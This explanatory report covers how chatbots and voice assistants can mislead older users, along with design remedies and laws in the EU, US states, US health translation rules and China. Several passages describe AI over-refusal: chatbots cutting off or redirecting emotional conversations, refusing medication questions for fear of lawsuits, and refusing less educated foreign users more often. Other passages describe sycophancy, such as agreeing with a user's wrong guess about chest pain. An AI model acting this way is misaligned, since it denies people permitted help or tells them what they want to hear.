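Labels and links don't work in a spoken answer. A smart speaker can name a source, but the listener can't open it, skim it or go back two sentences. People who speak to a chatbot because of arthritis or poor sight therefore lose some of the protection a screen offers. A spoken answer can still include words such as "I'm not sure", which is a strong reason to express doubt in the answer itself instead of in a line at the bottom of the screen.

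Research on older people and spoken explanations deals mainly with reminders and alarms. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 older adults watched storyboards in which a voice assistant explained its actions. Participants rated a warm, agreeable assistant more favourably whatever evidence it gave. Explanations based on live information from the home did particularly well in emergencies. *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that agreeableness didn't affect how intelligent an assistant seemed.

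These are ratings of the assistant, and none of the participants had to notice an error. A warm voice could have both benefits and drawbacks, since Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot. Many people don't want warmth in an emergency. One man in the interviews with 23 older adults said he would be angry with an assistant that spoke sweetly while his kitchen might be burning.

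A voice assistant could start its answer by naming the source, as in "The leaflet for this medicine says...", and then offer to send the page to the user's phone or to a relative. It could also repeat the important word in the question before answering, as in "You're asking about amoxicillin, is that right?" This takes three seconds and could catch an error such as "amoxicillin" for "aspirin". These ideas are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help older people catch mistakes.

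Large type is less controversial. Yu and colleagues used large, high-contrast text on all their screens, so their results don't show what difference it makes. Large type clearly makes answers easier to read, but it also pushes links and warnings further down a small screen, where a user may never scroll. A company that lets people enlarge the text should check where the warning ends up.

### Pauses, first guesses and questions back

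Some designs make people think before they accept an answer, by having them wait, confirm that they are sure, or give their own answer before they see the chatbot's. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance. In the student experiment mentioned earlier, those who had to reflect first also accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

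Having people give their own answer before they see the chatbot's works because a disagreement between the two is a reason to stop and check. Without an answer of their own, they have nothing to compare the chatbot's explanation with. But many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer. Those who do have one may make things worse by typing it in. If a man writes that his chest pain is probably a pulled muscle, a sycophantic chatbot may agree with him. A better design would hide his guess from the language model and show it to him next to the finished answer.

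Pauses also delay people, which matters most when mistakes are most serious. An "Are you sure?" message makes sense before someone changes the dose of a tablet, but not before someone calls an ambulance. If the chatbot shows it before every recipe, people will learn to tap "yes" without reading. Limiting pauses to steps that are risky and hard to undo would avoid much of the annoyance, provided the chatbot can recognise those steps.

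A question from the chatbot also interrupts people, but it gives them something to do. Warnings tell users to be careful but don't explain how, and many of Zhou and colleagues' participants couldn't say how to do that. A user who is asked "Did the headache start suddenly?" learns which detail matters, and their reply may prevent a wrong answer. In the trial in Google's health app, people felt better prepared for an appointment when the chatbot asked about their situation. But Hua and colleagues found that models seldom ask when they should.

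For older people with poor memory, one question at a time is probably better than a list of six. Even then, they may misunderstand a question or give up, and someone with a dripping tap may not want to answer a series of questions before getting help. The chatbot should ask a question only when the answer would change its advice.

### Contact with a trusted person

People who doubt an answer often want to ask somebody they know. Many older people in China already send a chatbot's medical advice to their children. A chatbot could make this easier with a large button that sends the question and answer to a chosen relative, or one that phones a pharmacist. This would help people who can't find or judge a web page. It would do little for someone whose children visit once a month, unless the button reached a professional who answers the phone.

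Such a feature could also take control away from the user. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Tensions*, interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Sometimes the chatbot refused to go on, changed its tone or directed them elsewhere for safety reasons. Participants described this as an interruption or as losing control of the conversation, and for some it added to their distress. Being sent elsewhere can feel like rejection in an emotional conversation, and a person asking about a boiler would probably mind less. But people with health questions may mind a lot, because some of them turn to AI to search privately.

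Repeated warnings can hurt people as well as annoy them. In the storyboard interviews, a woman whose husband had begun to forget small things said that he had once left the stove on and that this had affected his sense of self. If the assistant kept warning him, and did so too politely, "it might actually make him feel worse." He might also turn it off and then get no warning when he needed one.

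Some couples in the same interviews welcomed explanations that let them follow each other's daily routines. The same information could feel like surveillance if a son received it without his father's agreement. A chatbot that contacts relatives automatically may catch more mistakes, but it may also lead people to stop asking about anything embarrassing. Users would keep more control if they chose in advance who receives the answers, saw each message before it went and decided whether to send it. They would still have to notice when something needs a second opinion, so the chatbot could suggest sending the answer when a mistake could do serious harm.

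## Laws and public bodies

Unless a law requires features like these, companies choose whether to add them. Most laws so far concern exploitation, disguise or companies' promises. Few deal with chatbots that are simply wrong, such as one that tells a 78-year-old man he can safely take ibuprofen with ramipril, his blood-pressure tablet.

| Rule | Who must act | From | Does it cover an ordinary wrong answer? |
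|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Companies that sell or use AI | 2 February 2025 | No |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Companies that offer chatbots | 2 August 2026 | No |
| EU high-risk rules for AI in medical devices | Manufacturers | 2 August 2028 | Indirectly, through testing |
| EU product liability | Manufacturers | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Unsettled |
| California AB 489 | Developers and companies that use their AI | 1 January 2026 | No |
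| New York S7263 | Chatbot owners and operators | Still a bill in March 2026 | Yes, if only a licensed person may give the advice |
| US rule on machine translation | Health providers with federal funding | July 2024 | Yes, for critical texts |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Companion services | 15 July 2026 | No |

### Exploiting age or disability

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if four conditions are all met:

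1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits one of those vulnerabilities.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour substantially.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm to the person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

In its non-binding 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission gives the example of AI that targets older people with personalised scams. It adds that ordinary assistants and health apps are unaffected unless they meet all four conditions.

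The man with the ibuprofen may well come to significant harm, but the chatbot didn't exploit his age, because it would have given the same wrong answer to anyone with his tablets. The guidelines similarly treat a badly designed app that disabled people can't use as inaccessible, not as exploiting their disability.

A company can break the ban without meaning to. In explaining a related ban on manipulation, the Commission describes a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If the company could have foreseen serious harm and did nothing to prevent it, its good intentions are no defence. A chatbot that learned to keep confused people talking by agreeing with whatever they believed about their medicines might be a similar case, though a regulator would still have to show that it exploited their confusion.

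Low digital literacy isn't on the list of protected vulnerabilities. The guidelines note that poorer people are often less digitally literate, but this ban doesn't protect a well-paid man of 45 who can barely use a computer.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer chatbots in the EU have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state, in terms similar to Lee and See's, that the notice should help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust.

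A company may use text, speech or a symbol to tell people they are dealing with AI, but some methods aren't enough on their own, including a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", a statement that "this system uses LLMs", and a tone at the start of a phone call. The Commission recommends simple wording close to the box where people type, particularly for users with lower digital literacy.

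The law makes an exception where it is obvious that the other party is AI, but under the guidelines a company can't rely on this if the general public, including older people and people with low AI literacy, can use the system. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for older users, and for anyone using AI in areas such as health advice where people are more easily misled.

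Companies seldom know how old a user is, so they may have to remind everyone or no one. According to the guidelines, people stop paying attention to notices they see too often.

Telling people that a chatbot is AI doesn't show them whether its answer is right. The company behind the ibuprofen answer could comply fully with this duty without changing that answer. Someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose already knows what it is, so the notice will probably help most on a helpdesk or phone line, where a caller might mistake the voice for a person's.

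The disclosure duty doesn't cover some everyday tools. The Commission lists automated translation tools among the systems that don't interact directly with people, and AI built into a home appliance needs no notice if it only helps run the appliance. A chatbot's maker must still disclose that it is a chatbot, even if it translates a letter during a conversation.

A separate duty requires companies to mark generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed several of the AI Act's deadlines, gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Readers can't see these marks, so the marks could help them only if an app detected them and displayed a notice. For example, a messaging app could tell a father that the medical advice his daughter had forwarded came from AI.

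### Chatbots that sound like doctors

California law already barred people from using titles that imply a health licence they don't have. The California Legislature's *CA AB489* now lets licensing boards enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses such terms in its advertising or in how it works. The California Board of Psychology told the people it regulates that, from 1 January 2026, they must not use AI in a way that leads the public to believe a licensed professional is giving the advice.

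The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and SEIU California, a union that includes health workers, sponsored this law, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). The board also supported it.

A chatbot called "Dr Anna" that claimed to be a physician would probably break this law even if all its answers were right. The law doesn't stop a chatbot with no title from giving wrong answers about ibuprofen. It removes one false reason to trust an answer, which should matter most to people who judge advice by who seems to be giving it. But readers in Shekar and colleagues' study trusted inaccurate AI answers even without a title or label.

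### When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

In the EU, the US and the UK, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A symptom checker sold for deciding who needs an ambulance is likely to be a device. A general chatbot offered for information can stay outside the rules, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain every day. Regulators also look at advertising, so a company can't easily advertise a diagnosis and deny it in the small print.

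US law exempts some software that helps clinicians decide on treatment, if they can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that does the same for patients, who are less able to judge its advice.

The maker of a device has to show evidence of safety and performance, and report serious incidents after the sale. These duties may reduce the number of wrong answers, but they don't guarantee that any particular answer is right. How much they help would also depend on the tests, because testing only the software would miss the failures that Bean and colleagues saw when people used it.

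In the EU, AI in medical devices that need an outside assessor will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A July 2026 regulation postponed these requirements by a year, to 2 August 2028. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product. The regulation narrowed that definition to exclude AI used solely for convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that suggests washing machine programmes would be exempt, but one that tells people whether their gas boiler is safe to restart might not be.

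### Who pays when an answer does harm

The clearest case about an ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot was brought against Air Canada. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard that the airline's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. This contradicted another page on the airline's website. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right information on that page. The tribunal said he had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another, and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars.

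This makes the company responsible for checking the chatbot's answers, which helps people who find checking hard. But Moffatt was a paying customer asking about the airline's own fares. It is much less clear what a company owes someone who asks a free, general-purpose chatbot about their medication.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

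Whether this covers a wrong answer depends on whether the answer counts as part of the software's behaviour or as information, such as the contents of an e-book, which the directive's preamble excludes. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product.

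A chatbot company could argue that bad advice on ibuprofen is just like the newspaper's horseradish column. The man's lawyer could reply that the newspaper printed the same text for everybody, while the chatbot answered the man's question, and that a program that regularly gets such answers wrong is working badly. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet settled the question.

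A New York bill, S7263, would give users a more direct claim. It would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that professional licensing laws prevent an unlicensed person from giving. Users could sue for their actual losses and, if the violation was wilful, for legal costs as well. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, they could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses out the technology. A company couldn't avoid liability by displaying a notice that its chatbot isn't human.

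StateScoop reports that a Senate committee passed the bill 6–0. The law firm Dechert writes that the bill reached its third reading on 4 March 2026 but still had to pass both chambers and go to the governor for review.

Supporters of the New York bill want people to get advice from trained professionals who answer for their mistakes, according to TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot which invents a licence number is a real problem, but objects that the bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. For example, a leaflet may say that ibuprofen can be risky with some blood-pressure tablets, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that gives the same warning to a man who has just listed his tablets is practising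 medicine. A cautious company might avoid the question by having its chatbot refuse to answer him.

### Translations in American health care

US health providers that receive federal money already have a duty that reaches mistakes made in good faith, though only for translation. They may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*:

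- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

An instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" would meet at least the second condition. The rule was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026.

Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the US health department proposed the rule because the studies it reviewed found machine translation error rates too high for health care. Translation programs have improved since, but the rule doesn't distinguish between languages they handle well, such as Spanish, and those they don't, such as Somali.

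The review may also come late. The department's letter asked for it "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. A patient could therefore go home with a wrong instruction before anyone checks it. Professional translation often takes days, so a hospital that fears breaking the rule might give the patient only the English text. That would also be risky, since the ban on discrimination covers unintentional acts, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an American advocacy group.

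The same rule limits when relatives can interpret. A hospital can't require patients to bring their own interpreter, and it can use a child to interpret only temporarily in an emergency. An adult companion may interpret if the patient requests it privately in the presence of a qualified interpreter and the hospital considers it appropriate. This protects, for example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to hear about a symptom.

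None of these rules apply to a patient who photographs a medicine label at home to translate it, because the duty falls on the provider. Most everyday translation happens without a provider involved.

### China's rules for AI companions

Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 explicitly mention older users. They cover AI that imitates a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must give elderly users guidance on healthy use, display prominent risk warnings, respond promptly to their requests for help and protect their rights.

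Other parts of the rules could help older people just as much. Providers must not cater excessively to users or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, which is close to banning the worst sycophancy. If a user's life or a large part of their property seems to be in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Older people whose children visit only occasionally might welcome or resent this.

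These rules exempt customer-service bots and services that only answer factual questions. They would therefore not protect the 71-year-old woman who turned to AI to sort out her medicines if she used an ordinary chatbot. If she asked a virtual companion instead, its provider would have to give her a risk warning but would not have to ensure that the answer was right. The fines are also small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation harms people's life or health.

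### Training for staff, but not for customers

The AI Act's literacy duty covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. It has never required companies to teach their customers, and the July 2026 regulation weakened it. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation attributes the change to complaints that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for smaller firms.

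Governments also have a duty to help, but mainly to help companies. The EU's AI Office has collected more than 40 examples of literacy programmes from firms and public bodies, according to data.europa.eu. A retired person looking for a free class depends on libraries, charities and national budgets. The US Digital Equity Act set aside $2.75 billion for digital skills and access, and named people aged 60 and over as one of the groups it should reach. But President Trump announced in May 2025 that he was ending the programme.

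Paying for more courses would be the least intrusive of these measures. But there is little evidence that courses improve people's judgement of chatbot answers, so a government would be wise to pay for trials of the courses as well.

### Whether protection should depend on age

Supporters of special protection for older people argue that the harm is concentrated among them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that older people may have reduced cognitive capacities, even without dementia, and that this and lower digital literacy make them prime targets for scams. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that similar worries about minors and older adults motivated China's rules. Older people also take more medicines, so the same wrong answer can do them more harm. Age is also a simple criterion, whereas a company that wanted to protect only people with poor judgement would have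 to test everyone's judgement.

The main objection to rules based on age is that age is only weakly linked to skill. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 250 of them aged 65 or over, and 40% of the older group and 20% of the younger group struggle with computers. That makes 100 older people and 150 younger ones. A rule for everyone aged 65 and over would cover 150 people who don't need it and miss 150 who do, even though older people in this town are twice as likely to struggle.

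The other objection is paternalism. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the bans on manipulation and exploitation exist to protect people's ability to make their own decisions. A reminder every few minutes, or a call to a user's son, can take away some of that ability. The assumption that older people are easier to mislead may also be wrong. In the American headline surveys, people aged 60 and over believed false headlines less than young adults did.

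Some Chinese critics of the new rules want finer categories of vulnerable people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on more precise regulation of human-like AI, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the use of a single criterion and propose adding mental condition, which would include a depressed man of 40. But a company could only apply that criterion by judging people's mental state, perhaps from their conversations, and many users would find that more intrusive than being asked their age.

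There is a good case both for rules that mention age and for rules that protect everyone, but they suit different dangers. Scammers pick out older people, so it makes sense for a ban on exploitation to mention age. A wrong answer about ibuprofen can mislead anyone, and the danger depends on the question and the person's medicines. A rule could require chatbots to give a warning, or ask about other tablets, whenever somebody asks about combining medicines. This would protect a 78-year-old without asking his age, and would also protect a less technical person of 45.

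### Restricting advice when no professional is available

The New York bill assumes that people who can't ask a chatbot will ask a professional. Many can't, because they have no regular doctor, can't get an appointment or can't pay for a visit. If companies stopped answering health questions, these people would lose a source of advice without getting another.

This argument is weaker for Americans aged 50 and over. In KFF's poll, they gave such reasons for using AI much less often than people under 30 did. For questions about symptoms, losing the chatbot might also do less harm than expected, since chatbot users did no better than the control group in Bean and colleagues' trial. However, the trial used older models, and its participants could all search the web, whereas someone who can't read a foreign prescription label may have no source other than the chatbot.

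Chatbots may also refuse some people more often than others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude Opus refused less educated foreign users more often. If the threat of lawsuits made companies more cautious, the people with the fewest alternatives could be the first to be refused help.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making companies liable for particular failures rather than for any advice their chatbots give. A company might have to pay if its chatbot told someone with clear signs of an emergency to wait, or approved a dangerous combination of medicines without asking what else the person took. The chatbot could still explain what a blood test measures, or translate the label on a box of tablets, without the company risking a lawsuit.
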